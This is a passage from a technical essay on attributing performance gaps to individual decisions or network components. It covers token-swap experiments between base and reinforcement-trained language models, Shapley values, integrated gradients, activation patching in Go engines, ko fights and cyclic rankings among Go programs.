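Akgül and colleagues also cite evidence that training on high-entropy tokens alone works as well as training on all tokens. But successful training on a small subset doesn't by itself show that the subset is special, because *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) finds that a random 20% of tokens is enough to estimate the training objective. It also finds, however, that subsets chosen by different criteria are not interchangeable.

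Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared several ways of choosing positions. They used Qwen3-0.6B as the base model and Qwen3-8B, a much larger reasoning model, as the helper, and averaged the results over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Positions where the larger model steps in | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
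| none | 0% | 13.0% |
| chosen at random | 25% | 26.4% |
| the beginning of the response | 25% | 25.7% |
| where the models differ most | 4% | 29.1% |

Choosing positions by disagreement is clearly more efficient than choosing them at random, but random choice is a weak baseline because most random swaps fall where the models agree and change little. A random quarter of the positions includes only about a quarter of the important disagreements, yet swapping those positions still doubled the accuracy.

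Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative control in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They paired Qwen3-4B with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, and let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. To separate the effect of the trained model's choices from the benefit of not choosing at random, they also tested a setup that used the base model's most likely token at these positions. Both setups started with the same word, which raised accuracy to 13.2%. Accuracy then rose to 14.7% with the base model's tokens and 18.4% with the trained model's, so most of the gain after the first word came from the trained model's choices.

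### One token changes everything after it

Every swapped token becomes part of the text that both models continue from, so the swaps also change what the base model writes afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model alone and 6,504 for the trained model alone. The swaps led the base model to write about twice as much text as it did on its own.

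This is the shift in visited states that the lemma has to account for. In the forward DAPO test, 280 swaps raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, an average of 0.13 points per swap. But we can't conclude that each swap is worth 0.13 points, or that half the swaps would give half the gain.

Shen and colleagues found that the gain per swapped token shrank as more tokens were swapped. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. Raising the share of swapped tokens from 0.5% to 3% increased the share of problems solved by about 20 points, or 8 points per extra percent of tokens. Going from 3% to 13% added about 19 more points, or roughly 2 per extra percent.

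The value of a token also depends on where it appears. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. In the hardest problems that the mixture solved, pause and opening words made up under 3% of the effective swaps, while about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. A decision type such as "writes Wait" would therefore be a poor basis for a decomposition, because the skill seems to lie in writing it at the right points.

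*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with "Okay" in Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Inserting the word at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 38% to about 70%. Inserting it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

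### What can be split exactly

Some swap experiments give an additive decomposition, even though swaps don't have fixed values. Meng and colleagues also limited the number of switches, and once the limit was reached, the main model wrote the rest of the response alone. Accuracy changed gradually as they raised the limit.

These limited mixtures are hybrids like those in the proof of the lemma. In the forward direction, the trained model supplies the first $k$ swapped tokens and the base model generates the rest. The rise in accuracy from $k-1$ to $k$ is the average advantage of the $k$-th swap, measured against the base model as in the gain form. In the reverse direction, the trained model generates the rest, so each fall in accuracy is a term of the loss form. In both directions, the steps sum exactly to the difference between the full mixture and the main model.

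The twentieth swap is a different token in every response, so it might change the method in one and the wording in another. To learn which types of decision matter, researchers would have to sort the swaps by type before adding up their advantages, and none of these studies did so.

Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they separate the effect of the opening word from that of the later swaps. Their mixture always begins with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, so they also tested a base model forced to start with this word but given no other help.

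| Policy | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems | Increase over the row above | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 10.0% | – | – |
| base model with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% | 3.2 points | 35% |
| mixture with all swaps | 18.4% | 5.2 points | 56% |
| trained model | 19.3% | 0.9 points | 9% |

The shares sum to the whole gap because each row starts from the previous row's result, but they hold only for this order. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the later swaps without the opening, and they warn that the benefit of these swaps may include an interaction with it. They also warn against treating recovery rates from different interventions as separate causes that sum to the total. The last increase is too small to interpret, since the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

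The opening can account for much more of the gap in other models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed only the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's response (a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay"), and accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model also roughly matched a trained model's accuracy when it continued from openings that the trained model had written. In the gain form, the opening would therefore account for nearly the whole gap.

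The difference from Zhang and colleagues' 35% may come from the models or from the problems, which are easier in the Olmo test. Either way, a statement like "4% of tokens carry the improvement" doesn't identify a unique set of decisions. Hundreds of swaps spread through a response can be sufficient in one case, and two tokens in another.

### When the mixture beats the stronger model

Some mixtures do better than the stronger model alone. On AIME 2025, Meng and colleagues' mixture with SimpleRL solved over 14% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 12.7%. With only 30 problems, the difference could easily be noise. It may also reflect the choice of stopping point, since the results in the table above were taken after accuracy had already reached the trained model's level.

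Other cases of recovery above 100% come from the choice of comparison. Shen and colleagues report that with 13% of tokens swapped, their small base model recovered 157% of the gap to a reasoning model of the same size, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. But a much larger model supplied the tokens. The base model recovered 86% of the gap to that larger model by the same measure, and 61% by average accuracy.

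The strongest evidence of a real advantage comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave each policy up to 256 attempts per problem.

| | Base model | Mixture | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 10.3% | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | 61.6% | 67.5% | 61.4% |

The mixture's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. A likely reason is variety. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the trained model produced only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 9.7 for the mixture and 15.6 for the base model. Repeating nearly the same attempt 256 times is less useful than trying different ones. (Zhang and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that variety causes the difference.)

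On a single attempt, the swaps add 8.7 points and the trained model's remaining differences add 0.8. With 256 attempts, the same swaps add 5.9 points and the remaining differences subtract 6.1, so the overall gap is close to zero even though the two models still make very different choices. The confidence interval for the 5.9-point gain just includes zero.

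## Attribution over decisions compared with attribution inside the network

The performance difference lemma and swap experiments divide a policy's result among its decisions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, also call dividing up credit attribution, but they usually divide a single output of a network, such as its evaluation of one Go position, among the network's inputs or internal parts.

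| Method | What it divides | Among what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| performance difference lemma | the overall gap between two policies | decisions | a baseline policy |
| Shapley value over decisions | the same gap | decisions | a baseline policy, averaged over all orders of swapping |
| integrated gradients | one output for one input | parts of the input | a baseline input, such as a black image |
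| activation patching | nothing; it tests how much of a change in output one part can produce | internal activations | a second input |
| attribution graph | one output for one input | internal units | those units being inactive |

Suppose an engine plays a surprising move in the corner. An analyst studying decisions might find that the move gained 3 points over an average professional's choice, while one studying the network might find that the network's evaluation depended mainly on two weak white stones nearby. Both findings can be right, and neither follows from the other.

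### The Shapley value of a decision

The Shapley value can be used in both kinds of analysis because it can divide any total among any set of participants. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds when people work together. Each participant's credit is the amount the total changes when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join one at a time.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so whichever party joins second is decisive. Each party joins second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with 2 seats.

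In the complex-or-simple example, the participants are two decisions, the choice of position and the play that follows. The score is 0.5 if the weak player makes both decisions, 0.3 if the strong player makes only the choice, 0.6 if the strong player takes over only the play, and 0.9 if the strong player does both. The strong player's decisions can be substituted in either order.

| Order of swapping | Credit for the choice | Credit for the play |
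|---|---|---|
| choice, then play | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 |
| play, then choice | 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 |
| average (Shapley value) | +0.05 | +0.35 |

The upper row is the gain form of the lemma and the middle row is the loss form. With two decisions, these are the only two possible orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the two forms. With 60 decisions there are about $10^{82}$ orders, but the lemma still uses only two.

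For $n$ participants, let $v(C)$ be the result when the strong policy makes only the decisions in the set $C$. The Shapley value of decision $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right]$$

The sum covers every set $C$ that leaves out $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

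- **Efficiency:** the credits sum to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two participants who always add the same amount get the same credit.
- **Nullity:** a participant who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if the total is a weighted sum of two other totals, so are the credits. A decision's credit over a whole match is therefore the average of its credits in the individual games.

(Beechey and colleagues describe nullity as a consequence of the other three properties. But sharing the total equally among everyone satisfies those three and violates nullity, so all four are needed.)

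The Shapley value also splits each interaction equally among the decisions involved. Each of the two decisions here gets the effect of swapping it in alone plus half of the 0.5 interaction: −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. An interaction among three decisions would be split into thirds.

An equal split satisfies the four fairness properties, but it doesn't determine which decision caused the interaction. The possible swaps have effects of −0.2 and +0.3, so the credit of 0.05 isn't the effect of any of them.

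Equal splitting also makes the credits depend on how the analyst groups decisions. Suppose three decisions are worth 0.6 together and nothing unless all three are right. Each gets 0.2, so two of them together get 0.4. If the analyst merges those two into a single decision type, the 0.6 is split two ways and the merged type gets only 0.3. The terms of the lemma don't have this problem, because their order is fixed and merging types only adds their terms.

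### Turning the weak player into the strong one gradually

Computing a Shapley value directly requires the result for every possible set of swapped decisions. For 60 decisions, that is about $10^{18}$ sets. There is a shortcut if both players are programs. Let $\pi_\alpha$ be a mixed player who, at each decision, uses the strong policy with probability $\alpha$ and the baseline otherwise. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the weak player turns into the strong one, and the Shapley value of decision $h$ is

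$$\phi_h=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}\left[\sum_a\left(\sigma(a|s_h)-\beta(a|s_h)\right)A^{\pi_\alpha}_h(s_h,a)\right]d\alpha$$

Here the games and the values come from the same mixed player. In the example, the choice of position contributes at a rate of $-0.2+0.5\alpha$, which averages to 0.05. The rate rises with $\alpha$ because complications become more attractive as the player handling them improves. The play contributes at a rate of $0.1+0.5\alpha$, which averages to 0.35.

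At $\alpha=0$ the two rates sum to −0.1, and at $\alpha=1$ they sum to 0.9. These are the two wrong totals that came from taking both the games and the values from one player. Neither total equals the gap of 0.4, but their average does. (With more than two decisions, the rates are usually not straight lines, so intermediate mixtures are needed too.)

In practice, an analyst could play matches with ten or so values of $\alpha$ and estimate the advantages in each. This works for two engines, or for a language model and its base model, but not for a comparison with professionals, because randomly handing half of a professional's decisions to an engine would change how the professional plays.

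### Sharing credit among the things a policy observes

Beechey and colleagues instead use Shapley values to divide credit among the features of a state, such as the contents of each square on a board. They distinguish three totals that earlier work often confused: the probability of an action, the expected result, and a prediction of the expected result.

Their example is a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving. Both roads from the first junction are equally long, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map.

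To find out what a feature contributes, Beechey and colleagues hide it and let the car act on the remaining features. If the car can't read the sign at all, it turns left or right with equal probability. As the table shows, the direction and the distance get equal credit in this example, because either is enough to identify the junction.

| Junction | Probability of the turn taken | Expected result | Predicted result |
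|---|---|---|---|
| right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the result. The lemma also gives this decision zero credit, because a disagreement between equally good actions contributes nothing. At the next junction, the car's expected score is 9 points if it can read the sign and 4 if it has to guess, so the two features share credit for the 5-point difference.

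Those 5 points are also a term of the loss form, with the car that can read signs as the strong policy and the same car guessing as the baseline. So as long as the car visits each state at most once, the Shapley values for the expected result split one decision's contribution among the features the policy observed. Weighting these values by how often the guessing car reaches each state would split the whole gap between the two cars by both decision and feature.

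But the baseline here is a policy that receives no observations. A Go engine would play terribly without access to the board, and so would a professional. So the features that matter most in this comparison are the ones any competent player needs, and they may have nothing to do with why the engine is superhuman.

The choice of total also matters. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Beechey and colleagues consider a position in which the player must block a line or lose. When the total is the expected result, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, because they are the reason to block. When it is the predicted result, every square gets zero, because the prediction is a draw in every position. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper from the group, concludes that Shapley values applied to a value function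 explain its predictions and have no relation to the agent's performance. This is a serious limitation for research on Go engines, because many studies try to explain the network's evaluation.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Beechey and colleagues describe Minesweeper on a 4×4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as at the feasible limit of exact calculation. A Go board has 361 points, which gives about $5\times10^{108}$ sets of points to hide. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a network to predict the Shapley values in all states, which avoids starting again for each one. Hiding features changes how the agent acts, so explaining the expected result also requires the value of many altered policies. Beechey and Şimşek train a single value function to cover all of these policies.

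### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. It takes little compute but can miss an input that clearly matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of the input.

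Integrated gradients, their alternative, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. This property, called completeness, corresponds to Shapley's efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough in practice.

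The calculation with the mixed player has the same form, with the probability of using the strong policy as the input. In that calculation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree exactly, but for a general function they can differ. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is always the smaller input along the straight line between those points. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

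Integrated gradients also requires a baseline input. For images, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black picture or another input for which the output is near zero. In Go, an empty board would be the obvious choice, but the straight line from it to the actual position passes through boards where each occupied point holds, for example, only three tenths of a stone. The network has never trained on such boards, so its gradients there may not mean much.

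### When credits don't predict the effect of a change

The strongest objection to these methods is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns using attributions to infer what a model would do if one input changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan. If the attribution method is complete and linear, and the model could be any member of a reasonably rich class, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

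With a single input, for example, completeness fixes the attribution as the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline inputs. Changing the function far from $x$ can produce any attribution while leaving its behaviour near $x$ the same. A positive attribution is therefore possible whether the function is rising, falling or flat at $x$.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

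The same problem can arise with decisions. In the complex-or-simple example, the choice of position has a Shapley value of +0.05, but a weak player who copies only that choice loses 0.2. The credits have to sum to 0.4, so the credit for position includes half of the interaction, and a reader might mistake it for the effect of changing that choice alone.

Complete attributions are still useful for dividing a total, but the theorem shows that dividing a total doesn't also tell us what happens when one thing changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether ten inputs affect a sufficiently smooth model, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. For decisions, the direct query is a swap experiment, which measures the effect itself.

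In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a proof of a different limit, checked in the language Lean. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank their importance in opposite orders. A single ranking for all the models is therefore wrong for at least one of them, unless it ties the two features. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties between features that can replace each other.

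Two Go networks of equal strength could likewise rely on different cues for the same judgement, so an explanation of one network may not explain superhuman Go in general. Decision contributions avoid this particular problem. Two programs that always choose the same moves have the same contributions, even if they work differently inside, provided the analyst uses the same baseline and evaluator for both.

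### Patching: how a Go network reads ladders

Activation patching is closer to a swap experiment. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies some internal activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

The ladder, a basic sequence in Go, is a good test case. The attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a chain of stones, and the defender extends it each time, so the chain zigzags across the board. The attacker captures it when it reaches the edge. But if another of the defender's stones (a ladder breaker) is in its path, the chain connects to that stone and escapes, and the attacker shouldn't have started the ladder. Whether a ladder works can therefore depend on a stone far from the fight.

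Leela Zero's network receives no ready-made information about ladders. In a 2023 experiment with 50 pairs of positions, it gave the attacker's next move a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The measure of each patch was

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

so 0% means that the patch did nothing and 100% means that it reproduced the whole effect of the breaker. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Copying a single channel in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. The next most influential channel reached only 15.7%.

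This is strong evidence that the information passes through that channel, but weaker evidence about how the network reads ladders in general. The channel behaved almost identically when a stone was moved so that there was no ladder, so it seems to respond to something about a stone in the path rather than to the ladder itself. It also serves only one of the four diagonal directions. The calculation that feeds it is spread widely, since 154 combinations of layer and channel together accounted for only 31.5% of the effect.

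The experiment also does not show how much the skill helps in a game. Strong players rarely play out ladders that fail, so the channel might matter in many games or in few. The channel accounts for 79.9% of one change in one kind of position, and that share has no fixed relation to points or wins.

Attribution graphs extend this work from single channels to chains of influence. Researchers first train a substitute for parts of the network, built from units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given input, they then draw an arrow from one unit to another whenever the first unit's activity adds to the second's, and label the arrow with the amount. In a Go network, such a graph might lead from a few stones to a unit for "this group has only one eye", and from there to the evaluation. The amounts add up only within the substitute, and any difference between the substitute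 and the original network remains as an unexplained error.

### Self-repair

Removing a part of a network can make it look less important than it is, because later parts sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. Suppose a component adds 2 to the score of the correct answer. If a later component adds 1.5 more than usual when the first is removed, the score falls by only 0.5. An analyst who relies on removal alone would conclude that the first component contributes a quarter of what it normally does.

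Redundant decisions cause the same problem, as with the two checks that catch the same mistake. Researchers can investigate redundancy inside the network too, by removing both components together or by removing the earlier one while holding the later ones at their usual activity. They can also measure a component's direct effect on the output separately from its total effect, which includes effects that pass through later layers. In Leela Zero, the layers before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, yet patching the first five changed it greatly, because later layers use what those five compute.

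Compensation is a problem when the question is what a component normally does, so the other components should then be held fixed. They should be allowed to adjust when the question is how much worse the network would be without that component. The loss form of the lemma allows the same kind of adjustment for decisions, because the strong policy takes over after the weak player's move and recovers as much as it can. For example, the mistake in the three-switch Go position lost no points when a second ten-point switch was available.

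### Stones and shapes

Other studies divide a Go network's evaluation among the stones on the board. In an early example, *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined ELF OpenGo's network. To explain a new move, they first trained separate networks to imitate the original from only part of the board, which narrowed down the region that mattered. They then traced which existing stones activated the same internal units as the new stone.

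Four-dan players labelled how strongly they thought each stone worked with the new move. The similarity between their labels and the method's results was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. About 53% of the weight fell on the same stones, on the usual definition of similarity. The players rated the explanations 3.7 out of 5 on average, between "acceptable" and "good".

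These scores are hard to interpret because a low similarity could mean either that the method is wrong or that the network evaluates the position differently from humans. The second possibility is of most interest here. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to compare with.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for combinations of stones in KataGo's evaluation. They chose ten stones and evaluated all 1,024 boards that result from removing some of them. From these they calculated an interaction for every set of stones, which is what the set adds beyond all the smaller sets inside it:

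$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

Here $v(T)$ is the evaluation when, of the ten stones, only those in $T$ remain. For two participants, the formula gives the interaction used throughout. In the complex-or-simple example, that is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also allowed for sets in which any one stone is enough to produce the effect. They found that more than 90% of the interactions were small, but explaining the evaluation of one board still took 100 to 250 interactions.

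They therefore calculated a single credit for each of 50 shapes that professionals had helped select. The grouping problem described above applies here, so the credit for a shape generally differs from the sum of its stones' Shapley values. The difference comes from interactions that involve some but not all of the shape's stones.

Some results matched the professionals' judgement. For example, one white stone lowered the credit of its shape because it was a wasted move. Other results puzzled them. In one game, a three-stone shape got a credit of +1.00 for White, while another that shared two of those stones got −1.15. The evaluation is the logarithm of White's odds of winning, so these credits correspond to multiplying the odds by about 2.7 and 0.3.

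Zhou and colleagues hope that such cases will teach players something new, but the cases might also be artefacts. Removing stones produces boards unlike those in real games, often with far more stones of one colour, and KataGo's evaluation is biased on such boards. Zhou and colleagues correct for the average bias, but this can't fix errors that depend on which stones are missing. A stronger test would use a puzzling shape to predict which moves are good in new positions and play those positions out.

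### Pricing a skill and explaining it

On the five tests for a decomposition, decision methods and network methods have different weaknesses.

| Test | The lemma over decisions | Shapley values or integrated gradients over inputs | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts sum to the total | yes, to the overall gap | yes, to the change in one output | no |
| Someone can measure each part | only with good values for every position reached | yes, though Shapley values need approximation for large inputs | yes, with access to the network's internals |
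| Each part is local | depends on who plays the rest of the game | depends on the other inputs | depends on the other components |
| It names its baseline | a policy | an input or a set of inputs | a second input |
| It survives changes of method | depends on the order, the unit and the evaluator | depends on the baseline, and can change when the network is retrained | depends on the second input and the measure of output |

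The first row matters most for explaining where a superhuman advantage comes from. Attributions to inputs or components can pass the additivity test perfectly, but they divide the evaluation of one position rather than the gap between two players. Decision contributions do divide that gap, but they don't explain how the better player found the better move. For example, a table showing that KataGo gains 4 points per game in fights would do little to help a professional fight better.

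KataGo's blunders with ring-shaped groups show how the two kinds of attribution could complement each other. Decision methods can find the moves at which KataGo loses these games and how much each one worsens its position, but they can't explain why it misjudges the group. One hypothesis, which we can test only by looking inside the network, is that the network passes information about eyes from point to point, so that around a ring it counts the same partial eye several times.

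The most direct way to combine the methods is to turn a component into a baseline policy. A researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Use the lemma to find a type of decision that accounts for much of the gap, such as moves that depend on a distant stone.
2. Use patching on pairs of such positions to find the components involved.
3. Disable those components and let the damaged program play full games against a fixed opponent.
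4. Apply the lemma again, with the damaged program as the baseline.

The total from the last step measures how much the components contribute in points or win rate, and its terms show which decisions that contribution comes from. Suppose disabling the ladder channels lowers Leela Zero's score by 4 points per game. If 3.5 of those points are lost in positions with ladders, the explanation from patching accounts for most of what the channels do. If only 1 is, the channels have some other use that wasn't visible in the ladder positions.

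The same procedure would work for search. Taking KataGo's network without search as the baseline, researchers could use the lemma to divide what search adds to win rate or score among openings, fights and endgames. They should also run the ladder experiment with and without search, because trying out moves in search may reveal that a ladder fails even when the network can no longer recognise it.

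None of the Go studies above went this far. The ladder experiment didn't use search or play games, and the studies of stones and shapes explained evaluations without measuring results. Every step is possible with existing tools for openly available engines such as KataGo and Leela Zero. The hard part is getting values for the damaged program that are accurate enough to distinguish a real loss from an evaluator's error.

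## When contributions do not add up

Even with a perfect evaluator, a decision's contribution can change when the analyst counts the decisions in another order or chooses another opponent. For each decision to have one fixed contribution, with all of them summing to the overall gap, three premises must hold:

- The effect of a decision does not depend on the other decisions.
- The opponent or environment stays the same.
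- Worth belongs to single actions, not to the whole strategy.

Independent Go endgames nearly meet all three conditions if the analyst scores each move by how much it changes the mean value. Ko fights, opponents with different weaknesses, and bluffing each violate one condition.

### Ko threats link distant regions

A player who wants to recapture in a ko must first play elsewhere. The best such move is a ko threat, which threatens to gain so much that the opponent has to answer it. The player may then recapture.

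Suppose a ko in one corner is worth 9 points to Black if Black wins it and nothing if White does. Black can win it with one more move. White needs two moves, one to capture the ko stone and another to secure the corner. The only other open region is {4|0}, and it is White's turn.

- **Without a threat:** White captures the ko stone. Black can't recapture yet and takes the 4 points. White secures the corner, and Black scores 4.
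- **With a threat:** In a distant corner, Black can threaten to gain 20 points, though White can answer and leave nothing. White captures the ko stone, Black makes the threat, White answers, and Black recaptures. White has no threats, so White reduces the other region to 0. Black wins the ko and scores 9.

The threat is therefore worth 5 points, although the distant corner ends up worth nothing. In the notation for regions, the corner is {{20|0}|0}. Müller, Berlekamp and Spight point out in *Generalized Thermography* that such regions have a mean of zero, and that adding any number of them to a board without ko or other loops doesn't change the score. With a ko on the board, a threat's value depends on how many other threats there are.

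| Black's threats | White's threats | Black's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |

The size of the threat matters too. If Black threatened only 7 points, White would ignore the threat and win the ko, and Black would score 7 points instead of 9.

Suppose a strong Black differs from the baseline in two decisions. It starts the ko, while the baseline gives up the corner, and it keeps the threat, while the baseline plays a move that removes it. White moves next in every case.

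| | Threat removed | Threat kept |
|---|---|---|
| Corner given up | 0 | 0 |
| Ko started | 4 | 9 |

The overall gap is 9 points. Keeping the threat contributes nothing if the analyst swaps it in first and 5 points if second. Starting the ko contributes 4 points if swapped in first and 9 if second. The position gives no reason to prefer either order.

Decisions made at different times can also depend on each other. A strong player may enter a position that only a strong player can handle, as in the complex-or-simple example, where the two decisions had an interaction of 0.5.

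### How to value a ko

Berlekamp extends thermographs to ko by naming one player the komaster of each region. The komaster has enough threats to win the ko there, but after recapturing must finish the ko with the next move and is taxed for both moves. This rule summarizes the threats on the rest of the board by who would win the ko.

In the example, Black needs one move to win the ko and White needs two, so the two outcomes are three moves apart and each move is worth a third of the 9 points. The ko has a temperature of 3. Its mean is 6 before White captures and 3 afterwards, whoever is komaster. In Berlekamp's own example, Black gets 24 points or White gets 9. The difference is 33, so each move is worth 11 and the two means are 13 and 2.

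Berlekamp calls a ko placid if its mean is the same for either komaster. Threats have little effect on a placid ko when the board has many other moves of similar size, because the player who loses the ko plays twice in a row elsewhere. According to Berlekamp, Yonghoan Kim found that a threat is then typically worth only a small multiple of the difference between one region's temperature and the next. The threat in the example was worth as much as 5 points because the board had only one other region to play in.

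In a hyperactive ko, the mean depends on who is komaster. One position from traditional Go literature, the "thousand-year ko", has a mean of 7⅔ if Black is komaster and 1 if White is. An analyst who doesn't know which player will have more threats can say only that the mean lies between those two numbers.

These problems are common. Müller and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with small corner positions, ko affected every position with seven or more empty points. They say their method still gives good results in all but the rarest ko fights, although games with loops do not generally have a unique mean or temperature.

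Another solution is to treat linked decisions as one unit. The ko and the threat then have a joint contribution of 9 points, and there is no order to choose. Levin and Chockler similarly rank groups of states in Atari games.

However, larger units are less informative. A long ko fight may involve threats in every part of the board, and if the analyst merges all of them, only the total contribution is left.

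Engines could help decide which regions to merge. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) tries out moves in a position and records how each one changes KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. It uses these changes to build a network of connections and calculate a measure of tension. The rise and fall of tension during a game hardly changed when KataGo's search increased from 20 visits to 200. If a trial move in one corner changes the predicted ownership of another, the two corners probably belong in the same unit. However, this test would miss a ko threat that KataGo expects the opponent to answer.

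### Rock, paper, scissors among Go programs

The Elo system rates all players on a single scale. It would give rock, paper and scissors equal ratings and predict a 50% chance of winning in each pairing, although paper always beats rock.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the part of the results that a single scale can explain from the part that it can't. Let $A_{ij}$ measure how well player $i$ does against player $j$, with $A_{ji}=-A_{ij}$. For $n$ players,

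$$A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+C_{ij},\qquad r_i=\frac1n\sum_j A_{ij}$$

The strength $r_i$ is the player's average result. The differences in strength are the transitive part, and the remainder, $C_{ij}$, is the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues apply the split to the logarithm of the odds of winning, which is infinite for a player who always wins. The table below therefore uses the win rate minus 50%, for which the same formula works. The players are the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with its value network and one with its policy network.

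| Pairing | First player's win rate | Minus 50% | Difference in strength | Cyclic part | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| value version against policy version | 70% | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 | 41% |
| policy version against Zen | 100% | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 | 42% |

The strengths are +10 for the policy version, +3.3 for the value version and −13.3 for Zen. They wrongly predict that the policy version beats the value version and that the value version beats Zen. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs give the same two wrong predictions. With three players, the cyclic part is the same for every pairing around the circle and equals the average of the three results.

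Balduzzi and colleagues also extend Elo by giving each player two more numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, besides the rating. The quantity that predicts the odds is then

$$r_i-r_j+c_{i1}c_{j2}-c_{i2}c_{j1}$$

The extra terms can represent a cycle because they change sign when the players change places. The new predictions for the three rows are 72%, 98% and 55%, so the right player is the favourite each time.

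The cyclic part can be large even when the players don't form a cycle. *The Network HHD* (2020) gives an example in which A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time and C beats A 49% of the time. A is still the best player and C the worst. If all three figures were 51%, the cyclic part would be tiny, but there would be no best player.

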